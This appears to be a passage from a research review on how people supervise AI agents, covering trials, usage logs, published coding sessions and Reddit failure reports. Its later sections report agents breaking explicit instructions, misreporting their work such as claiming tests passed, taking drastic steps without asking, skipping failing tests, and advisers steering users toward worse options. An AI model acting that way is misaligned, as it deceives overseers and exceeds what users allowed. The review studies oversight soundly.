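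The trial can't show whether agents are especially persuasive, because nobody in it received the same arguments from a colleague or a written report. Still, its analysts behaved very differently from the national-security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source in the study by Logg and colleagues. Those professionals had already committed to an estimate when they saw the advice, which was only a number. Most of the analysts heard the agent's preference before committing to anything, along with reasons that fitted their data.

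### Whether following the agent was a mistake

The analysts who followed the agent were deferring to it rather than over-relying on it, and this was arguably reasonable. They were new to farming, had limited time, and heard honest arguments from a system that was good at the technical work. Someone with no view of their own has little reason to reject a sound argument for a defensible option.

The agent also seems to have improved the rest of the analysis. The researchers compared the 50 analysts who used it with 11 who worked without AI. According to 新智元, graders who did not know who had used AI found serious errors of method or code in 6 of the 11 analyses done without AI and 3 of the 50 done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

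This comparison is much weaker evidence than the randomized part of the trial. According to 新智元, the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or working habits. The gap in errors is too wide to be due to chance, but those differences could explain part of it. The agent's good code is also not evidence that its preferences deserve any weight on open questions. In this trial, a coin toss determined those preferences, so they contained no information.

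The analysts usually heard arguments for only one side, though those arguments may have had merit. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and in 39% of the decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Most of them would presumably have accepted the opposite case if the coin had landed the other way, and if so, they had not really compared the two options.

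Any single decision made this way does little harm, since both options were defensible. But the analyst misleads a board by presenting the conclusion as expert judgement when other defensible choices might have reversed it. The analysts could have run the calculation both ways and told the board whether the answer changed. With an agent to write the code, this would have taken little extra work. Turner similarly wants to be able to explain how the conclusions might change under the alternatives before he puts his name to an analysis.

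In everyday use, the agent's preferences are not assigned at random, which may make the problem worse. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it any preferences, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If unaided experts would split evenly on one of these questions, and they followed the agent as often as the analysts did, about 86% of them would make the same choice. Teams working separately could then appear to confirm each other's conclusions when they had all taken the same advice. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this false consensus.

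Deferring to an AI adviser is also risky when it works against the user, and people may not notice when it does. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. The two advisers with a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker. Even so, 87% of participants called one of these advisers helpful and 79% called the other helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. The participants were taking advice on personal choices rather than supervising an agent at work, but they had the advantage that one option was clearly better.

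### Expertise and invalid solutions

Expertise should be more useful when an agent makes a real error, because an expert can recognise that something is wrong. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, tested this by watching 20 professionals at a large technology company work on the same data-science task while thinking aloud. Five were data scientists, five were software engineers, five were product managers and five were designers. All of them used GitHub Copilot in agent mode with the same model and had 30 minutes.

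The company had used the task to assess job applicants. Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that did not record who had left, a limitation stated in the instructions. They had to create a substitute for the missing information, and the agent tended to do this in a circular way. For example, it might label everyone who works very long hours as likely to leave, and then use working hours to predict who will leave. Such a model looks at least 90% accurate, but only because the agent derived the labels from the same data the model uses to predict them.

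Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of their 11 creators noticed it. Ma and colleagues classed participants as experts or novices based on how the participants rated their own data-science skills and experience. The flaw appeared in seven of the nine models by novices and four of the six by experts, so expertise gave weak protection at best. Only two people showed in the interview that they had noticed or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were experienced data scientists.

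Experts differed from novices more clearly in how they worked. They tended to explore the data before letting the agent build anything, split the task into parts and question the agent's assumptions. Novices more often pasted in the whole task description and accepted the result. The table groups participants by how they reviewed the agent's work, excluding one who refused to let it build a model.

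| How they reviewed the work | People | Experts among them | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticised and redirected it | 4 | 4 | 16% | 62% |
| Asked questions about it | 6 | 1 | 46% | 53% |
| Checked it superficially | 9 | 3 | 79% | 52% |

Completeness measures how much of the required work a participant submitted, and validity measures whether the work avoided mistakes such as the circular one. The people who reviewed most critically finished very little. One data scientist understood everything the researchers asked about but completed only an eighth of the task. Two designers submitted complete work but could not explain how their models were built.

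Across the whole group, people who kept more decisions for themselves completed less (a rank correlation of −0.59) and understood more (+0.73). Ma and colleagues also conclude that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The differences in the table are only about ten points. Average validity was 62% among participants with better understanding and 51% among those with worse understanding, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

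Experts who delegated heavily could lose the benefit of knowing the subject. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. One of them handed the job to three subagents, which are agents that work on parts of a task, and ran out of time before he could review their work. Experts still averaged 51% for understanding, compared with 22% for novices.

Two participants asked the agent to check its own work, or had agents criticise one another. Both handed in everything the task required, but neither found the circular definition. Participants missed a similar error in a separate exercise without AI, where none noticed that the text of the analysis they were reviewing did not match its near-zero results. Some of the failures in the main task may therefore have more to do with how people read a finished analysis than with agents.

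The time limit probably made it harder to both finish and understand the work, since the original job applicants had several days. The sample is also small, and participants chose how much to delegate, so those who delegated more may have differed in other ways. Expertise may help more than this study suggests. In Anthropic's usage data, which covers a larger sample, people who know the subject succeed more often with Claude Code and recover more easily from errors.

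Skilled people can also do worse with predictive tools, which predate AI agents. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Six readers are too few to support a general rule.

### Believed and actual speed

Seven of the 12 novices in the study by Ma and colleagues also kept less control over AI in the session than they had said beforehand, and none kept more. Those who trusted AI more were more confident in the result (a correlation of +0.68), but their work was not measurably better.

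The best-known example of such a misjudgement comes from a 2025 randomized trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. As Ma and colleagues summarise the result, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had actually made them about 20% slower.

The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and is now out of date. In February 2026, METR reported that many developers were declining to take part in its attempt to update the result, or holding back some of their tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. The new data therefore probably lacked the people and tasks that benefit most from AI, and METR considered its new estimates unreliable and likely to understate the gain in speed. The comparison group in the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues may have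 the opposite problem, because it consisted of people willing to work without an agent.

Developers may well keep misjudging how AI affects their speed even after it stops slowing them down. A developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it, so everyday experience does little to correct the mistake. For the same reason, workers' own estimates of the time they save are weak evidence, whether AI actually speeds them up or slows them down.

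### Learning to correct an agent's work

An expert's ability to question an agent comes from years of doing the work, and people who start their careers with AI may get less of that practice. Anthropic tested a small part of this concern in a randomized trial with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. The engineers knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. One group taught themselves from a short explanation and some starter code. The other group had the same materials and an AI assistant in a sidebar, which could see their code and write the correct solution if they asked.

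Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and the group that had worked by hand scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Those with the assistant had finished their work about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

Anthropic's explanation is that people who worked by hand ran into more errors and had to solve them. This is plausible, because many of those errors involved the same ideas as the quiz. Scores also varied widely among participants who used AI. The four who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. Two who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result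 averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the better learners may have been more interested or more able to begin with.

The trial studied people learning something new, so it provides little evidence on whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have. Participants took the quiz straight after the task, so we can't tell whether the gap would last, and nobody had to correct an AI system's code on a real project. People could lose more practice with an agent that repairs its own mistakes, but testing this would require a trial that compares such an agent with the kind of assistant used here.

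## Usage data from the companies that run AI agents

Most of the studies described so far took an hour or two, which is too short to show how people's supervision changes once they are used to an agent. The companies that run agents can follow people for months as they use agents for their own work. The companies' logs record instructions, the agent's actions, the permissions users give or refuse, interruptions, and the time of each.

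A log can't show what the user was looking at or thinking. A user who approves a command after four seconds may have recognised it as harmless or clicked without reading it, and the log entry would be the same. Logs also don't record whether an action was correct, so a company doesn't know which of millions of approved actions were mistakes. It usually can't see what happens later either, such as a colleague reviewing the code before release.

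### Auto-approval and interruptions

Anthropic's February 2026 study examined interactive sessions with Claude Code and 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

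The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so most turns leave little time to interrupt. Turn length in ordinary use hardly changed between October 2025 and January 2026, but the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause. People may also have trusted the agent more or given it bigger jobs.

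The experienced users were unusually keen. The figures on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, including weekends. People who got poor results had probably stopped using Claude Code long before reaching that number. The rise in auto-approve may therefore partly reflect who stayed, rather than individuals changing their habits. Comparing the same people's early and late sessions would show how much of the rise is due to who stayed.

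For its customers' agents, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Anthropic also sampled tool calls rather than jobs, so a job with 200 actions counts 200 times as much as a job with one. But customers may review an agent's work in ways that Anthropic can't see.

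### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. Of these stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 11% to get approval before acting.

These stops bring the user back into the task without requiring constant attention, but they work only if the agent detects its own uncertainty. The agent's questions can also influence the user's answer, as they did in the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, so a user who picks from an agent's list may not be deciding very independently.

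People's reasons for interrupting were more varied than the word "correction" suggests. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrected something. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in only about 3 turns out of 100:

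0.09 × 0.32 ≈ 0.029

### How both can rise together

People who let an agent act without asking also interrupt it more. For example, a hypothetical programmer's agent makes a mistake in 20 of every 100 turns. At first she approves each action separately, and later she switches to auto-approve and watches the agent work.

| In 100 turns | Approving each action | Watching the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a mistake | 20 | 20 |
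| She refuses the action when asked | 14 | 0 |
| She interrupts | 1 | 9 |
| She misses the mistake | 5 | 11 |

Once the agent stops asking for approval, she can stop an action only by interrupting. Her interruptions rise from 1 to 9, but she misses more than twice as many mistakes. With other numbers she could have missed fewer, so a rising interruption rate can accompany either better or worse oversight.

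This switch alone would have to be very powerful to explain Anthropic's figures. Suppose that auto-approved sessions account for 20% of new users' turns and 40% of experienced users' turns, and that everyone interrupts at one fixed rate when approving actions and another when watching. Only rates of 1% and 21% fit the data:

new users: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

experienced users: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

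A 21-fold difference is possible, but it seems more likely that something else contributed. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Separate interruption rates for sessions with and without auto-approve would help settle this.

### Active monitoring or eroding oversight

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but in a different way. In its view, their interruptions indicate some form of active monitoring, and good oversight means being able to step in when it matters. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data less favorably, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new users. The interruption rate nearly doubled with experience, but even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

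Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. An agent produces more than its user can read and keeps asking for permission, so the user falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work and gets worse at recognising errors. The paper also warns of a feedback loop. If companies treat approvals as evidence of success, training may favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which tired users approve quickly.

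That loop is a prediction, and much of the evidence for the rest comes from other kinds of work, including colonoscopy and essay writing with chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues do not discuss Anthropic's interruption data. Anthropic's February study doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed.

Both sides agree that approval prompts cause fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and its newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. The agent and its users were also changing, so the increase doesn't show that people became less careful.

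Even a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that a user is careless. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful and she refuses 30. Her oversight is perfect if she refuses exactly the harmful ones, but she would have the same approval rate if she refused 30 at random and stopped only about one harmful request.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. They may save their attention for plans because a plan covers a whole job, while a permission prompt may be one of hundreds. But their objections may not always improve the plan, since people's edits didn't always do so in the experiment by He and colleagues.

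The strongest evidence of approval fatigue comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain all of this difference, because people who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

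These testers did much worse than the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues, who refused 45% of forbidden requests even when they saw only a short description. One likely reason is that half the requests in that study were forbidden, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, as they might at work. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command wouldn't have damaged anything of theirs.

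The test supports Mitchell and colleagues on approval prompts, but it doesn't show whether people who use auto-approve monitor the agent well. Experienced users may be switching from approval prompts, which work badly, to monitoring, which may not work any better.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several measurements that could help, including planted errors, review times and rates of disagreement. The two readings predict different results:

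| Measurement | If experienced users monitor actively | If oversight erodes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in auto-approved sessions | Users stop as many as before, or more | Users stop fewer as months pass |
| Time spent reviewing | Rises with the size and risk of the job | Stays flat or falls |
| Timing of interruptions | Soon after the agent goes wrong | Mostly after delays or obvious failures |

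Companies already have much of the data for the last two rows. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use to judge staff. People who know their reviews are being timed may also just leave the window open longer.

### Who plans and who executes

Besides interruptions, the share of decisions that users make is a sign of how much control they keep. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

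The study shows that people still set the direction, but the 70% figure may overstate their independence. When an agent recommends a design and the user answers "fine", the model that labels the decision has to credit either the user or the agent. If it credits the user, the analysts who followed the agent in the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues would appear to have made most of the important decisions themselves. The 80% figure for execution decisions credited to Claude is also ambiguous, because users may have checked some of those decisions carefully without changing anything.

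People who knew more about a task let Claude do more at a time. A novice's prompt set off about 5 actions, compared with 12 for an expert's. After adjusting for task type and several other factors, 15% of novice sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by intermediate users and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

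This suggests that people can delegate more without supervising less. Experts may give the agent longer jobs because they can describe precisely what they want and recognise when the work goes wrong. However, part of the pattern may come from how expertise was rated. The model rated each person's expertise from the session itself, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so people who helped the agent recover from mistakes were more likely to be rated as experts.

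Anthropic checked some labels against automatic records. For example, more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. Labels for who made a decision couldn't be checked this way, because no automatic record of that exists. The study also leaves out sessions that ran without a person, which make up a substantial share of activity, so it can't show how much oversight those sessions receive.

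### Several agents at once

A person who runs several agents can't watch all of them closely. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. In the week before 11 June 2026, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7% ran no more than one at a time, and 28.6% had five or more working at once at some point.

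The heaviest users delegate more work than they could possibly follow. At the 99th percentile of OpenAI's staff, agents ran for a combined 71 hours a day. Even if such a person did nothing for eight hours but supervise, she would have less than seven minutes for each hour of agent work:

(8 × 60) ÷ 71 ≈ 6.8 minutes

She could still review the results well, especially if tests catch most errors, but she couldn't follow the work closely enough to notice every mistake as it happened. The median employee's agents ran for only 2.5 hours, which would be much easier to follow closely.

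Requests are getting larger outside OpenAI too. In December 2025, 2.1% of Codex users with personal accounts made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. A model estimated how long the requests would take, using a small sample of people who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The share could also have risen because people sent more requests, since one large request a month was enough for a user to be counted.

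Johnston and colleagues measure how much people delegate, but not how often they approve, refuse or interrupt. OpenAI's staff are also unusual because they have no limits on use, they know the models well, and the company has trained them to use Codex in their work. Fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with nearly all OpenAI staff. The staff's habits may show where other workplaces are heading, but they are poor evidence of how most people supervise agents now.

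### Browser agents and repeated requests

Most of this evidence comes from coding agents, and software is unusually easy to test. Perplexity, an AI search company, has data on more everyday tasks. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, between July and October 2025. Personal tasks made up 55% of the requests to the agent. Shopping for goods and help with courses were among the most common uses.

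Early adopters again made a disproportionate share of requests. People who got access on the first day were 4.3% of users but made 18.9% of requests to the agent. On average, each made nine times as many requests as someone who joined after Comet opened to everyone. The analysis also excluded business customers and anyone who had refused to let Perplexity keep their data for training, a group that may be more cautious about agents.

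The study covers what people delegate, not how they supervise the agent. Because of Comet's design, its logs could add only limited evidence about supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Comet continues on its own once a user has started it, while ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations. A product that seldom asks for approval records few approvals or refusals, however cautious its users are.

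A later Perplexity study, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to comparing an information tool with an agent. It pairs nearly identical opening requests to Perplexity's search product and to Computer, its agent. There were 10,000 pairs, each from a single user (Buteau, *Agents change work by lowering the cost of execution*). Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for the search product.

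Matching requests in this way removes many differences between people and tasks, but it doesn't replace random assignment. Someone who makes the same request twice may be disappointed with the first answer or curious about a new product. The second attempt also benefits from what the user learned in the first.

After Computer's first response, people's follow-up messages shifted towards checking and extending the work. They expressed dissatisfaction in 1.3% of follow-ups, compared with 2.9% for the search product. Yang and colleagues take the lower rate as a sign of better quality, and they may well be right. But people complain only about faults they notice, and a 26-minute job has more places where a fault can go unnoticed. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, most of the people who missed a silent defect would have had no reason to complain.

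### New defaults and company interests

Anthropic's later data will be hard to compare with its February figures. At the time, people had to turn on auto-approve, so using it was at least partly a choice. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions started in auto mode for most individual and team subscribers who had not chosen another setting. In this mode, a classifier screens the agent's actions. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps on these plans.

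A new user who never opens the settings now gives the agent about as much freedom as many experienced users did in February. Interruptions may also fall because the classifier blocks bad actions before anyone needs to stop them. Neither change would show that people trust the agent more or pay less attention.

The 97% approval rate covers only the permission prompts that users still received. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

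Anthropic also has a commercial interest in people letting its agents run longer. In its February study, it advised policymakers against requiring approval for every action, and in its August article, it used the 97% figure to argue for auto mode. Both positions suit the company, though they may also be correct. OpenAI and Perplexity have similar interests, and all the researchers on the Codex paper were OpenAI employees or paid contractors.

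The companies publish some unflattering results. Anthropic reported that an early version of its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. The company also said auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. In the test with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of approving actions but asks for more independent confirmation that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

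Selective comparisons are a greater concern than false numbers. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the groups may have differed in their tasks and experience. The safety system may also have flagged sessions in the two modes at different rates. Outsiders have little access to such logs, so they can't check whether a fairer comparison would still show the gap.

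The change of default allows a better comparison. Many people had never chosen a setting, so their sessions switched to auto mode without any decision on their part. Anthropic could compare how often these people interrupted, reversed or repaired the agent's work in the weeks before and after the switch. With their consent, it could also plant harmless errors in some of those sessions and measure how many the users caught.

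## Public session records and users' reports of agent failures

Outside researchers can rarely inspect company logs, but some developers publish records of their own sessions with coding agents. Users also describe agents' failures on forums, and journalists report some of the worst cases. These sources show more fully what people correct and why, but they cover only what someone noticed and chose to share.

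### Coding sessions that developers publish

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from developers who had installed Entire, a tool that saves each conversation with a coding agent alongside the code it produced. Its first release, in April 2026, contained 6,000 sessions. By September it had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 589 people and more than 700 public software projects. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

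To find corrections, the researchers had a language model read each user message, along with the conversation before it, and sort it into one of four groups. In a correction, the user redirects the agent, for example by pointing out that it changed the wrong file. In a rejection, the user refuses the work without suggesting anything better, as in "undo that". In a failure report, the user says the result doesn't work. Everything else, such as a new task or a question, counts as normal progress.

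In the Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back in one of the first three ways after 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%.

The "correction" group includes people who change their minds and people who supply information the agent didn't have, so the agent didn't necessarily fail half the time. Another model rated the success of whole sessions from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of them scored at least 50. That figure is probably too high, because Entire doesn't save a session if the developer abandons the work completely. Still, pushback seems to be a normal part of getting a usable result from an agent.

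The 45.7% is also approximate, because the model agreed with human experts on 79 of 100 test messages about which were pushback. If all 21 errors went in the same direction, the true rate could be about 20 points higher or lower, though some of the errors probably cancel out. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking such labels at face value.

Developers pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote some of it themselves, so people who leave the writing to an agent still object to what they see. But they may object mainly to visible problems, and insecure code often runs normally, like the silent defects that most programmers missed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. A security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in work that the agent wrote almost entirely, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code. The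 projects differed, though, and two of the scanner's rules produced nearly half of the warnings.

Some corrections never appear in the conversation. Of the lines agents wrote, 59% ended up in the saved version of the project, and developers deleted most of the rest themselves. A deleted line may have been wrong, or part of an experiment the developer no longer needed.

Developers often interrupt just before the agent starts to carry out a plan, when changing direction still takes little work. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls.

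### What developers object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined the objections more closely. They combined 5,785 early SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from another tool that saves conversations, giving 20,574 sessions in 1,639 projects. Developers used the agent either inside a code editor or from the command line, where people tend to hand over larger jobs.

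The researchers looked for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. A language model proposed 29,896 episodes. A second check discarded nearly half of them, for example because the developer had not complained. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of that sample genuine.

The table shows how often each kind of mismatch occurred. The columns add up to more than 100% because an episode can involve more than one kind.

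| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Made an error in running a command or tool | 3% | 2% | 4% |

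Someone who overrides a flight-delay forecast disputes only the answer. Faulty code and wrong diagnoses are the closest equivalents with coding agents, but neither is among the three most common kinds of failure. Developers more often corrected the agent's conduct, the scope of its work or its account of what it had done. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. Others treated a question about the code as permission to change it, or reported that a test had passed when it had not. In the first two cases, the developer would have reason to object even if the code was correct.

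In 44% of the episodes where the agent misread what a developer wanted, the request had left out something important. For example, one developer asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that scrolls endlessly instead of numbered pages.

Tang and colleagues report that users lost only effort and trust in 90.5% of the 16,118 episodes. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as the loss of unsaved work when an agent rewrote a project's history. These shares are rough because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time. The researchers also warn against concluding that agents are safe unsupervised, since the developers in these sessions were there to object.

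The conversation showed a resolution in only 1,504 episodes, or 9%. The agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91% of these, the developer took over in 6%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. The last figure doesn't show how often agents fix their own mistakes, because the sample included only episodes in which the developer objected. It left out any mistake that an agent fixed before someone complained. The problem may well have been fixed in the episodes with no visible resolution too, because people seldom write to an agent to confirm that a repair worked.

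Mismatches also tended to recur within a project. If one session contained a mismatch, the next session did too in 52% of cases, compared with 34% after a session without one. This may be because agents don't carry corrections over to the next session, but it could also be because some projects are harder or some developers are quicker to object.

### How 50% and 5% can both be right

In Anthropic's data, new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The 50% figure from SWE-chat measures something different, so it doesn't contradict these rates.

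| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Interruptions while the agent works | 5% to 9% of turns |
| Baumann and colleagues | Interruptions while the agent works | 4.5% of turns |
| Baumann and colleagues | Interruptions, plus pushback after the agent stops | 50.2% of turns |
| Tang and colleagues, command line | Episodes of mismatch | 5.1 per 100 turns |
| Tang and colleagues, code editor | Episodes of mismatch | 13.2 per 100 turns |

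The first two rows use nearly the same definition and have similar rates. Almost the whole gap between 5% and 50% comes from messages that people send after the agent has finished a turn, which is when most correction takes place.

Developers in SWE-chat interrupted slightly less than even the new users in Anthropic's data, perhaps because the populations differ. The SWE-chat developers are early adopters who agreed to publish their work, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project that makes Entire. Their median turn lasted about 20 seconds, compared with 45 in Anthropic's data, so they had less time to interrupt, although early adopters might be expected to interrupt as often as Anthropic's experienced users. The collection may also lack sessions in which someone stopped the agent and gave up.

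The fourth row is harder to reconcile with the third, because about 70% of the command-line sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed came from SWE-chat. The early release of SWE-chat showed pushback in 41% of turns, yet Tang and colleagues found only about 5 episodes per 100 turns.

A hypothetical session shows how this can happen. A programmer asks for a list of orders with pagination, and the agent builds an endless scroll. She writes that she wanted numbered pages. The agent adds them, and she reports that page two is empty. The agent tries again, but she reports that the page is still empty. Once it works, she changes her mind and asks the agent to remove the feature. She never interrupts the agent, so Anthropic's measure gives zero. Baumann and colleagues would count four messages of pushback. Tang and colleagues would probably count two episodes, because both complaints about page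 two concern the same fault and a change of mind is not the agent's failure. Their second check removes doubtful cases, which lowers the count further.

Users sometimes push back on things an agent could have avoided. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 89 recorded sessions with new agents and a language model that simulated the user by following the original developer's goals. They told one agent to repeat the actions that the developer had corrected, objected to or reverted, and another to avoid them. They scored each replay by how many goals the agent met and how many messages the user had to send. The agent that avoided those actions did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23, with 14 ties. This is only moderate evidence about real people, because the simulated user often asked for extra work that the developer had not requested.

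The interruption rate measures how often people stop an agent while it is working, and the pushback rate measures how often they ask for something different after seeing the result. Of these measures, the count of episodes best shows how often an agent visibly departs from what a developer wants. No figure in the table gives the share of an agent's mistakes that people catch.

### Failures that people describe on Reddit

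In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for delegation failures, which they define as departures from how the user expected the agent to carry out a task. The posts date from January 2025 to June 2026 and come from eight communities, several devoted to coding tools. The researchers used a language model to find the failures and sorted them into 23 categories.

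The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, which were just under 3% of all posts. Human reviewers agreed with about 95% of the failures it flagged, but it missed about a third of the failures the reviewers found.

| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Keeps running without making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Gets approval for a plan, then does something else |
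| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports changing a file that it never changed |
| Exceeded or misjudged authority | 15.7% | Takes a drastic step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals one customer's booking to another |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Skips failing tests so that the rest pass |

An agent can misjudge its authority by taking drastic steps without asking or by stopping for permission after the user has told it to proceed. People complained more often about drastic steps (4.2% of failures) than about needless requests for permission (1.2%).

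The largest group of reported failures has no real counterpart among predictive tools. A predictive tool is finished once it produces a forecast, whereas an agent has to decide when to stop, and the user pays for the time and computing power it uses. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

These groups can't show whether bad conduct is more common than wrong answers, because Mittal and colleagues excluded cases where an agent simply couldn't solve a problem. The coding sessions are better evidence, since Tang and colleagues also counted faulty code. Even a good result may not satisfy someone whose agent went too far, and Pochampally and colleagues found that such users often regret delegating the task.

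Adherence failures fell from 31% to 21% of the Reddit reports over the 18 months, while broken instructions made up a growing share of mismatches in the coding sessions. These trends may not conflict, because both figures are shares of a changing total, and one kind of failure can become rarer while its share grows. Tang and colleagues found fewer mismatches per turn over time, so broken instructions may have declined more slowly than faulty code.

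### Why posts do not show how common a failure is

A count of Reddit posts can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks users delegated or how many went well. People also tend to post about what is frustrating, expensive or funny, and may not bother to report small daily annoyances.

Mittal and colleagues tested how much this matters by surveying 73 people who regularly use agents. Each person read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 failures and said whether they had experienced them. Between 14 and 17 people judged each failure.

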